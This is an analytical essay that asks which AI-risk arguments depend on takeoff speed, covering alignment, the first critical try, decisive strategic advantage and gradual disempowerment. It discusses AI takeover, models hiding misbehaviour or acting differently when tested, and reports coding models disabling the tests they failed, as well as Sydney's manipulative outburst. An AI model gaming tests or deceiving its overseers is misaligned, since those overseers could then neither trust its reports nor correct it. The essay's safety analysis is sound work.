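Instrumental convergence, the claim that a few means are useful for almost any goal, does not depend on the length of takeoff. An AI pursuing a goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody shuts it down or changes the goal, and if it has more resources. MIRI illustrates this kind of persistence with Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans at every obstacle but keeps playing to win.

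An AI with such a motive might still not act on it. Grace observes that control of the universe would, all else equal, help her find romance, but getting it would take so much that she never considers it as a plan. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful seizure of power and lose L from a failed one. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above L/(G + L), so if L is nine times G, the chance must be above 90%. Speed affects the chance of success, which depends on what defences people have built and how much they have already handed over to machines. Thirty years could raise or lower that chance.

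A slower pace can even strengthen a premise. Many people expect commercial pressure to make AI systems increasingly goal-directed. Grace points out that any such pressure has limited strength, so its effect depends on how long it acts. Pressure too weak to produce a dangerous agent within a year might produce one within thirty.

### Checking work that nobody understands

A third common premise is that people cannot reliably oversee a system much more capable than they are, because they can't foresee its strategies and it may be good enough at deception to hide them. Once AI is superintelligent, the gap between it and an unaided person is the same whether it took one year or thirty to get there, so changing the speed doesn't weaken the premise as a claim about unaided people.

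However, the overseers might have help from earlier AI systems. The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, would ask whether humans can align a system slightly below their own level, then whether humans and that system can align the next one, and so on. He thinks it is misleading to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. On his approach, the gap in capability between one system and the next is what matters. If takeoff multiplies some measure of capability by a thousand and developers get there in ten equal steps, each system is about twice as capable as the last. If they do it in two steps, each is about 32 times as capable.

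A longer path makes small steps easier to take, but people may still choose not to take them. The chain also fails if one of the helpers secretly works against its overseers, and more time removes that danger only if people can use the time to detect it.

### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time a safety method must work on an AI that could do irreversible harm if the method failed. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists problems that he thinks people are not on course to solve "in practice in time on the first critical try". In that phrase, "in time" refers to relative rates and "first critical try" to the structure of the problem. He says he is not claiming that the problems are impossible to solve in principle.

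The structural claim holds at any speed, almost by definition, because some AI system will be the first that could do irreversible harm. But some problems that people describe as allowing only one try don't have this structure. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that humanity has only one chance to deflect because astronomers noticed it late. With ten more years of warning, there might be time for a second mission. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability calls this kind of constraint a time limit and reserves "critical try" for cases where the attempt itself is likely to prevent another. A misaligned superintelligence fits the stricter definition because it could stop its makers from building a replacement.

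That essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), is Yudkowsky's fullest defence of the idea. Its three historical examples give different results when one changes the speed.

In November 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. More time would not have helped, because any repair depended on the software they had just overwritten.

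In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The failure would have been slow, but nobody could see it. A longer voyage might only have let more vapour build up.

The Maginot Line was a chain of French forts along the border. Its planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, leaving time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than the planners expected. If the crossing had taken a month, the French could have met them there, so this example depends on speed, unlike the two spacecraft examples.

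Yudkowsky lists rapidity and having only one try as separate curses. Another commenter describes all three disasters as control problems, in which a system drifts off course faster than its operators can correct it. On that description, slowing the drift helps only if the operators can see it and still act on it.

### Dragons in the comments

*The Problem*, which MIRI published in February 2025, says that AI with human-level generality will probably lead "quickly" to superintelligence. It adds that many of the problems relevant to superintelligence don't appear in weaker, safe systems, so people must solve them on the first critical try, "with little time to iterate". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon.

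The dispute began over the claim that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it does it far better than any human. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essays and computer code. Harms, who works at MIRI, agreed that the claim was exaggerated, and counted roughly eight years from passable to vastly superhuman play in Go and forty in chess. He suggested saying instead that people usually stop being competitive within a handful of years.

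Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, answered that this milder sentence would change the argument. If AI systems about as good as people at research and programming exist for several years before superintelligence, the danger will be much more obvious by the time superintelligence arrives. Researchers will have had human-level systems to study, and may have seen some of them misbehave and tried out remedies. They will also have been able to use those systems to work on safety.

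A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay thought there was about a 70% chance that most of its points also hold for a slow takeoff, but said they had not checked for this while editing. They also thought the distinction would distract a general audience. Shlegeris compared leaving it out to warning that America will be invaded on the east coast when you have no idea which coast it will be. A larger army may be the remedy either way, but nobody can assess the warning if it describes only one possibility. He gave the sentence about the first critical try as his example of a point that does not carry over to a slow takeoff.

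Yudkowsky denied this with an analogy in which you are raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down your city. All your experience with it comes from when it was too small to do that. Whether it takes a day or a decade to mature, you have to generalise correctly from the small dragon to the large one, and you don't get to learn from a mistake. The problem is the same if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, growing at different rates.

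Shlegeris accepted that the step exists and that nobody can cross it without some risk, but he objected that the story gives no reason to think the crossing will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody has tested that particular machine there. Anyone who thinks the crossing will probably fail has to explain what changes at the step and why that change should defeat precautions that worked before it.

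He then separated the level of capability at which AI systems begin plotting against people from the level at which they become able to win, which the story combines. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study it in systems too weak to succeed. If it starts much later, people will first have very capable systems that are not plotting, and can use them to prepare. The bad case is when the two levels are close together, and the calendar time between them depends on speed. If the interval is a tenth of the whole path, it lasts about five weeks in the one-year version and three years in the thirty-year version.

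This is a good argument against the claim that problems must appear too late to learn from, but it is less convincing where AI systems hide the problem. Another participant in the discussion compared a superintelligence to a satellite whose "test mode" and "launch mode" run on different software, where engineers may test only in test mode and must launch in the other. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a similar point, that an AI people can safely test does not see killing everyone as a realistic option, while the one that has to be safe does. If the system always knew it was being tested, thirty years of tests would be little better than one. Shlegeris agrees that this is why the step from one situation to the other is frightening, but only if the AI is already hostile when it gets there. He wants to use the earlier years to make that unlikely.

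### What human-level AI could do with the time

Greenblatt estimated how much those years would be worth. In his scenario, a company has AI systems that are better than the best human experts at research, and well enough aligned to try hard at safety work even when nobody can easily check it. Together they do the work of three million people, each copy runs about fifty times as fast as a person, and the company assigns a fifth of them to alignment. Two months would then be worth about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts, and six months would be worth about twenty-five years. He stresses that the error bars are wide.

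On these figures, whether takeoff lasts two months or two years makes an enormous difference, and thirty years would be more than enough. But the MIRI staff member called the calculation circular because it assumes that the first such systems are already aligned. They also saw no reason why AI labour should speed up safety research as much as capability research. If it doesn't, AI's growing usefulness widens the gap between the two, and extra years help only if somebody holds capability back or gives safety a larger share of the work. Because this argument is about the relative speed of safety and capability research, assuming a longer takeoff cannot settle it.

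Their probabilities differ less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. His median guess for the time between human-level systems and ones that are much harder to contain was about eighteen months, which he called a vibe more than a position. Greenblatt thought it about 60% likely that AI systems would not be secretly plotting until somewhat after they surpassed the top human experts at nearly everything. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that this would hold, that there would also be enough time, and that alignment research would be successfully handed over to AI. These are all informed guesses, not estimates derived from data.

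Yudkowsky doubted that two more years would save anyone. Most of those who replied to his later essay accept that alignment has to work on the first critical try. They quote Christiano, who agreed with this in 2022 but disagreed that experiments before that try teach nothing. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never said "nothing", and that what matters is whether people learn enough. By 2026, the two sides disagreed largely about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of the first dangerous one.

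### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky had offered Shlegeris a numerical illustration. Suppose two dozen things change between the systems whose failures people can survive and the systems whose failures they can't. Twelve of the changes show early signs, which alert researchers notice. The researchers anticipate six more and deliberately reproduce them in weaker systems. The last six take them by surprise. Two thirds of the solutions they had devised and tested still work after these surprises, but one third fail, which kills everyone.

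He doesn't say how many solutions there are, or why losing a third of them is fatal. Another commenter objected that two thirds should be plenty if the solutions back one another up. Take six solutions, each with an independent two-thirds chance of holding:

- If all six must hold, the chance of survival is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.
- If any four are enough, it is about 68%.
- If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)⁶, which is above 99%.

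The illustration is therefore compatible with both nearly certain death and nearly certain survival, depending on an assumption it leaves out. The result also depends on whether the six solutions are independent. If they share a single weakness, so that they hold or fail together, the chance is two thirds under all of these rules.

In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character asks whether the illustration makes a mistake that Yudkowsky himself has criticised. Splitting almost anything into enough steps can make it look improbable. Twenty-four steps at 95% each give an overall chance of about 29%, and an overall chance of 90% would require about 99.6% at each step. A sceptic could have used the same method to argue that no program would ever make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds and composition right all at once.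 A commenter replies that multiplying is valid if every step is necessary and each probability takes account of success in the earlier steps. The commenter also suggests looking at a team's record as evidence, because a team that keeps discovering problems only after they occur is less likely to prevent the next one.

Speed affects the chance of survival by changing how many surprises arrive together. Suppose there are six surprises, each with an independent one-in-three chance of defeating the precautions. If all six come between the last system whose failure is survivable and the first dangerous one, people have a 9% chance of surviving. If some come earlier, while failures are still survivable, and people notice the damage and repair it, the chance rises to 30% with three surprises left in that interval, 44% with two, and 67% with one.

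Surprises could be spread out far more easily over thirty years. In the discussion, one participant expected important changes to come mostly one at a time on any gradual path. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether anyone really expected AI systems to reach four milestones at well-separated times: improving themselves, surpassing every individual, surpassing humanity as a whole, and becoming able to take over.

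Even in the slowest takeoff, AI at some point goes from being unable to take over to being able to, and that change cannot happen while a takeover is still impossible. If it also has a one-in-three chance of defeating the precautions, the chance that they hold is at most 67% however slow the takeoff, which is a terrible bet with everyone's life. Shlegeris has to answer that the chance of defeat is much smaller than one in three if the AI isn't hostile at the time. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training produces, and a long takeoff supports it only indirectly, by giving people more chances to make it true.

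Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone would stop to make repairs. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests that its code had failed, and this had not led to a worldwide halt. Shlegeris expects companies to be far more reckless than his hopeful scenario requires. But Shlegeris was responding to the claim that dragons are just as dangerous however slowly they grow. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces his complaint that his opponents kept switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if AI improved gradually".

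### The verdicts

| Claim | What it assumes about speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable AI could have almost any goal (orthogonality) | Nothing | Holds at any speed, but says only what is possible |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a motive to survive and gain power (instrumental convergence) | Nothing about the motive; whether acting on it pays depends on the state of the world | The motive holds at any speed; an attempt to seize power does not follow from it |
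| People cannot oversee systems far more capable than they are | Nothing, if people work unaided; large steps between systems, if they have trustworthy AI help | Holds for unaided people; otherwise depends on the size of the steps |
| There will be a first critical try | Nothing | Holds at any speed |
| The first critical try will probably fail | Many untested changes arrive together, or early lessons do not carry over | Weaker on a slow path, though slowness alone does not refute it |
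| Problems appear too late to learn from | The time between the first signs and the ability to take over is shorter than people need | Rate-dependent, unless AI systems hide the signs |

Harms did a similar exercise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He concludes that its claims about alien goals and the drive for power do not depend on takeoff speed. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book's takeover story so that the AI improves itself little until after it has won, to show that their case does not need an intelligence explosion.

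Harms was answering Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, in which she wrote that everything in the book rests on such an explosion. In her reply to Harms, she withdrew that claim but maintained that the book needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, since otherwise people could learn from experience with the predecessors. She also questions whether there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over. Whether an AI can take over depends on how people and other AI systems respond, so whether it has a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else) depends partly on what the world is like by then.

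Collier made the opposite mistake in her review, inferring from slow and continuous progress that humanity gets more than one attempt. Harms is right that slow progress gives humanity more practice on easier problems, which is valuable but is not a second attempt at the hard one.

Shlegeris's own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), identifies where a hidden assumption enters the book's argument. He is sympathetic to the claim that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. To conclude that everyone will die, one must also assume either that the world will still look like today's or that the differences won't matter. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second assumption and say almost nothing to support it. Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

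In other arguments with this gap, phrases like "little time" and "no prior experience" often show where the assumption about speed came in.

### Who ends up doing the research

Shlegeris had pointed out another effect of speed in 2022, soon after he came to expect a slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, he argued, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, and people who worry about catastrophe will have to do most of the alignment research. If it is slow, weaker systems will misbehave in ways that annoy customers and cost money, and companies will do much of the work for commercial reasons. Several techniques that alignment researchers had proposed, such as using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, now seemed to him like things developers would try anyway.

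One commenter objected that companies have reason to fix the problems customers notice, which selects for problems nobody notices. For instance, training an AI on people's approval rewards it for looking good. Another commenter thought that people without any special fear of catastrophe were already doing most alignment research, so a slow takeoff was not needed to explain it.

Much of what Shlegeris described has since happened. Collier reports that far more people have taken an interest in AI safety, and that companies now train their models extensively to behave acceptably. She points to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. By 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility of that kind was extremely rare. Harms replies that one chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler", that others had reinforced their users' delusions, and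 that coding models were quietly disabling the tests they were supposed to pass.

Both descriptions fit the 2022 objection about visible problems. Commercial pressure has dealt with the failure everybody could see, and outsiders cannot easily tell what it has done about the rest. In the 2025 discussion, one participant cited Anthropic's own figures to argue that cheating by disabling tests was declining. A later reply, written after newer models came out, judged that these cheated much more than their predecessors and were better at it. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a sudden, apparently amazing success in alignment later, once a model had worked out what people want to see.

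Evidence of that kind would be very hard to interpret, but Shlegeris said what would change his mind. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. If every tenfold increase in the computing power behind AI brought surprises as strange as that, and nobody could find them in weaker models even after learning what to look for, he would start to expect another with each further increase.

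## Testing arguments about power and society by changing the speed

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted, most people could still lose their say over the future. One country might use AI to dominate the others, or governments might stop needing their citizens' work and then stop listening to them. We can test these claims the same way as the alignment arguments, by keeping the final technology fixed and changing how long it takes to arrive.

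### What a six-month lead is worth

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*. This is a claim about decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Trump did not mention speed, but the claim depends on it, because rivals usually catch up with the leader in a technology. Being first is decisive only if the leader gets far enough ahead before they do.

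The size of a technological lead is its length in time multiplied by the pace of progress. A "year of technology" here means what scientists and engineers achieve in a typical recent year. At today's pace, a six-month lead amounts to half a year of technology, which would seldom decide a war. If research speeds up to a century of progress per decade, the same lead amounts to five years of technology. At a century per year, it amounts to fifty, which is the difference between the armies of 1895, with no aeroplanes or tanks, and those of 1945, with jets and the atomic bomb.

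The military advantage of a lead depends on how fast new weapons enter use, rather than how fast they are designed. If laboratories produce a century's worth of designs every year but factories and armies can build and adopt only ten years' worth, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress in the field. Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not impose its will on the Soviet Union.

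A leader's advantage in output can also grow while its lead in months stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this happens when growth accelerates. Suppose the leader's output doubles in a year, then in six months, three months and six weeks, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After the first doubling, the leader produces 1.4 times as much as the rival. After the fourth, it produces 4.8 times as much. If every doubling took ten times as long and the rival were still six months behind, the leader would produce only 1.3 times as much after the fourth.

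This assumes the gap would stay at six months, which seems reasonable if rivals catch up by copying, hiring and stealing, because slower AI progress would not slow those down. If the gap stretched to five years along with everything else, the leader would again be 4.8 times as productive, but the other countries would have much longer to form an alliance or negotiate a treaty.

One power could also come to dominate slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia, helped by better military technology, expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and is still powerful largely because of that land. They think a country that claimed resources in space first might do the same on a far greater scale, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Such a country could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone. This version of the claim can be true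 without a fast takeoff, but only if the early advantage lasts.

### Cotra's yardstick

A decade ago, people who disagreed about AI risk were often divided over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra observes that even people who are fairly relaxed about the danger now often expect AGI within ten years. She thinks they still disagree with more worried people about timing, but about the timing of what happens after AGI. She suspects that many of them expect AGI very soon but don't expect it to transform the world until long afterwards.

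"AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague terms, so Cotra measures takeoff by its effects on physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year.

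People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for some months while the physical world changes little, and will then deliver centuries of technology within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on before progress can accelerate as much. They expect people to see this more gradual change coming, but still expect the world to be unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

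Cotra argues that many other disagreements stem from different estimates of the pace of technological progress. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, a country six months ahead would have a two-century lead in weapons technology, which would probably give it a decisive advantage. The pace also affects the case for slowing down, which Cotra finds attractive if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200.

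Her yardstick is better than arguing about definitions, but it is an average over many fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Because they count progress in every field, their "century" of progress could include very little that an army could use, so an argument about military dominance needs a separate figure for progress in weapons.

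Takeoff speed doesn't explain every disagreement either. For example, Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagree about whether lessons from weak AI systems will still hold for dangerous ones, and they could still disagree about this even if they agreed on Cotra's number. Cotra also warns that people with the shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean a less capable system, which makes their takeoff look longer because they measure it from an earlier point.

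### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, the world will more likely than not make a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Their model allows for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers duplicating one another's work. It implies that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even their conservative projection is that AI will increase research effort ten-million-fold, though all of this depends on AI being able to do researchers' work.

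To show what such a decade might be like, they compress the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

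If technology and people had both sped up tenfold, the same history would have happened faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another way to picture the speed-up, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that the danger comes from technology outpacing human judgement and institutions, which is a relative-rate claim.

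MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions during an intelligence explosion "grand challenges". Society would face many of these without an explosion, as they acknowledge, but would have longer to prepare. A sceptic might say that people need to prepare only for alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. In the table below, the middle column describes what would happen if the same changes were spread over a century, and the last column gives their view on the sceptic's point.

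| Challenge | If the changes take a century | Can people leave it to superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons, such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms | They still arrive, but defenders have longer to prepare | No, they may come first |
| A ruler with an army and civil service of loyal machines | Still possible, because the ruler needs few human supporters | No, that ruler might control the superintelligence |
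| A regime that fixes its values permanently | Still possible | No, the chance to prevent it may pass early |
| The rights of digital minds | The same questions, with longer to think about them | Not entirely, because early laws may last |
| Claims to resources in space | They still arise as launches get cheaper | Not entirely, because early treaties may last |
| Decisions that come faster than institutions can make them | Largely disappears | No, people and institutions stay slow even with good advice |
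| Molecular manufacturing, and technology that reshapes people's preferences | They still arrive | Mostly yes, since they will probably come late |

Only one of these challenges depends entirely on compression, though compression makes most of the others harder. Some opportunities also disappear whether progress is fast or slow. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree to share before either knows who will win, but afterwards the winner has no reason to. A slower race only gives them more time to negotiate before that point.

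MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but the overall risk need not be greater. A risk of 1% a year for ten years comes to 9.6%, and 0.1% a year for a century comes to 9.5%. Facing the same dangers in less time raises the total risk only if people handle each one less well when hurried, as Robert Kennedy thought they would have in 1962. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than ordinary progress.

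### Losing influence slowly

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, AI systems become better than human experts in one field after another, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer depend on them. It requires neither a compressed decade nor a seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes gradual disempowerment as a deliberate contrast to the sudden loss of control that people associate with fast takeoff.

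*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) summarises the political part of the argument. Governments respond to citizens largely because they depend on citizens' work and support. If most revenue came from taxing AI, governments would have less reason to care what citizens want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how the state is run. Their lack of influence illustrates the worry better than poverty would.

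People can therefore be prosperous and powerless at the same time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They can lose influence at almost any speed, but a slower loss might make it easier or harder to regain.

Suppose people's influence shrinks by a constant percentage each year. They object once they notice that they have lost a fifth of it, and they can reverse the loss only while they still have at least half. If they compare the present with a fixed starting point, they have the following amounts of time:

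| Influence lost per year | Time until people notice | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5% | 4 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 22 years | 47 years |

Slowness helps a great deal in this case. But suppose people compare the present only with how things were ten years ago. At 5% a year, they still notice in the fifth year. At 1% a year, they never lose more than about 10% of their influence in a decade, so they never object, and after 69 years half of it is gone. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why slow change is easier to correct if people judge it against a fixed record, and easier to miss if they judge it against recent memory.

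There are reasons to fear the second case. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which visible emergencies take up governments' attention while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. After thirty years there are still elections, but the representatives only ratify what algorithms recommend. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, though attending to emergencies first is a familiar habit. MacAskill and Moorhouse address a similar problem, in which each advance is too modest to alarm anyone. They propose agreeing beforehand on a trigger that would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A similar threshold for human influence would work as a fixed record, if people could agree on how to measure it.

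Noticing the problem may not be enough, because competition can make it hard for anyone to stop alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work fits human values less well, employers will still tend to prefer them. A worker or firm that sees the problem then has to join in or lose business.

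A slow loss of influence has to continue for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Fifty years would include many elections, recessions and political movements, any of which might interrupt it. Anyone who claims that the loss will become permanent has to explain why none of these would stop it.

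### Would values drift anyway?

The economist Robin Hanson has offered a different reason not to single out AI. People today hold values that would have shocked their ancestors, and their distant descendants will probably hold values that would shock them, even if nobody builds AI. If AI speeds up social change, and if we think of AI systems as descendants of a kind, then AI only makes this drift in values happen sooner. On this view, much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general.

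The argument is hard to answer for anyone who simply dislikes the values that AI might lead to. If they would accept those values in 2500, after centuries of ordinary change, they need to explain what is wrong with them in 2050 other than that they differ from ours, which would be equally true in 2500.

One possible answer is that the date matters to those who are alive. Murder is wrong even though the victim would have died eventually. Drift in values over five centuries happens mostly between generations, so few people see their own way of life disappear. If the same drift took twenty-five years, most adults would live through all of it and might lose their power or their lives to whoever held the new values.

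Another answer is that the process matters as well as the result. Values have usually changed as people argued, raised children and adapted to new conditions, and other people have been able to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that AI changes this process, because software increasingly selects what people read and watch, and culture then shapes how they vote and regulate. As evidence it cites the effects of social media algorithms on politics, which researchers still dispute. But if it is right about the mechanism, AI could lead people to values they would never otherwise have held, rather than just speeding up a change that was already coming.

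The drift may not even be inevitable, since MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways advanced AI could stop it. A regime could copy its values into AI systems that stay loyal forever, much as religions have preserved their scriptures unchanged, or parents could use new technology to make their children's beliefs permanent. People may have to choose between values that keep changing and ones that somebody has fixed. A defender of Hanson could reply that fixing them would be worse, and many people would agree. That is a good reason to tolerate drift, but AI could still affect whether it continues.

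### Is AI a normal technology?

Hanson grants that AI might greatly speed up social change, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it will. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits, so better models do not quickly have large effects.

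Much of their evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can cause serious harm. They examined about fifty uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The program AlphaZero mastered board games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car cannot safely learn by crashing.

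The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the reply takes the slow development of self-driving software as a sign that the software learns inefficiently, which future AI might not do.

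In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The two figures for doctors differ so much partly because they count different things, and neither shows how much the doctors relied on the answers.

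The two sides also need different measurements, because predicting wages or economic growth requires knowing how quickly the typical firm adopts AI, while predicting who gains power may require knowing about only a few actors. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and the military as the adopters that matter most in its scenario, and AI companies already have access to their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it needs a separate analysis. Their evidence on slow adoption is therefore strong for the economy but of little use for judging whether one country could gain a decisive advantage.

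They also disagree about what would happen if AI learned to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to lead to superintelligence, which could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the obstacles are outside the AI system and that a better design cannot remove them. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

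Their advice depends on speed as much as their forecast does. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to plan for what comes after the world they describe. They compare such planning to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Not planning is sensible if people will have decades to see the next stage coming, but it would be a serious mistake if they had two years.

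### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both groups signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, things would not be normal at all, and their framework would have failed.

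So both sides accept the same conditional claim but disagree about whether its condition will be met. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. They also thought strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, and that their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually enough.

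The two sides could agree on a good deal of policy without settling the date. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and neither would let present AI systems control critical infrastructure on their own. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one side expects one. They still disagree about alignment, which *AI 2027* treats as essential for strong AGI because it expects other controls to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on those controls.

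In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) restated the framework with an explicit exception for a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He now takes that possibility seriously, but denies that it would automatically produce superintelligence or transform the economy. New medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years. He also rejects the idea that the first country to reach some milestone will collect the economic rewards, because these depend on adoption over decades. If he is right, Trump's remark at the United Nations is false as a claim about the economy.

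Slow adoption would not remove the risk of gradual disempowerment, because the scenario is that AI spreads through society over decades. Narayanan says that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if those systems were aligned. He thinks policy and politics can prevent this, with a lot of hard work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will have less and less of the political influence they need to do that work.

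### Verdicts on power and society

| Claim | What it assumes about speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is six months ahead in AI will dominate the world | Weapons in use improve by decades or centuries in a single year | Rate-dependent |
| One power could come to dominate through growth or by claiming resources first | Nothing, if the early advantage lasts | Can hold at slow speeds, though rivals have longer to respond |
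| AI could let a few people rule without wider support | Nothing | Holds at any speed, but says only what is possible |
| Institutions will be too slow to handle the changes | Technology speeds up much more than people do | Rate-dependent, and specifically a relative-rate claim |
| People will gradually lose their influence for good | Progress continues for long enough, and people notice too late or cannot act | The loss can happen slowly; whether it is permanent depends on how people keep track of it and what power they still have |
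| Values will drift with or without AI | Nothing, unless somebody fixes them permanently | Probably true at any speed, but does not show that AI makes no difference |
| People can deal with AI's effects as they appear | The actors who matter most adopt AI slowly | Rate-dependent; both sides agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal |

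## Measuring how fast AI and AI safety are moving

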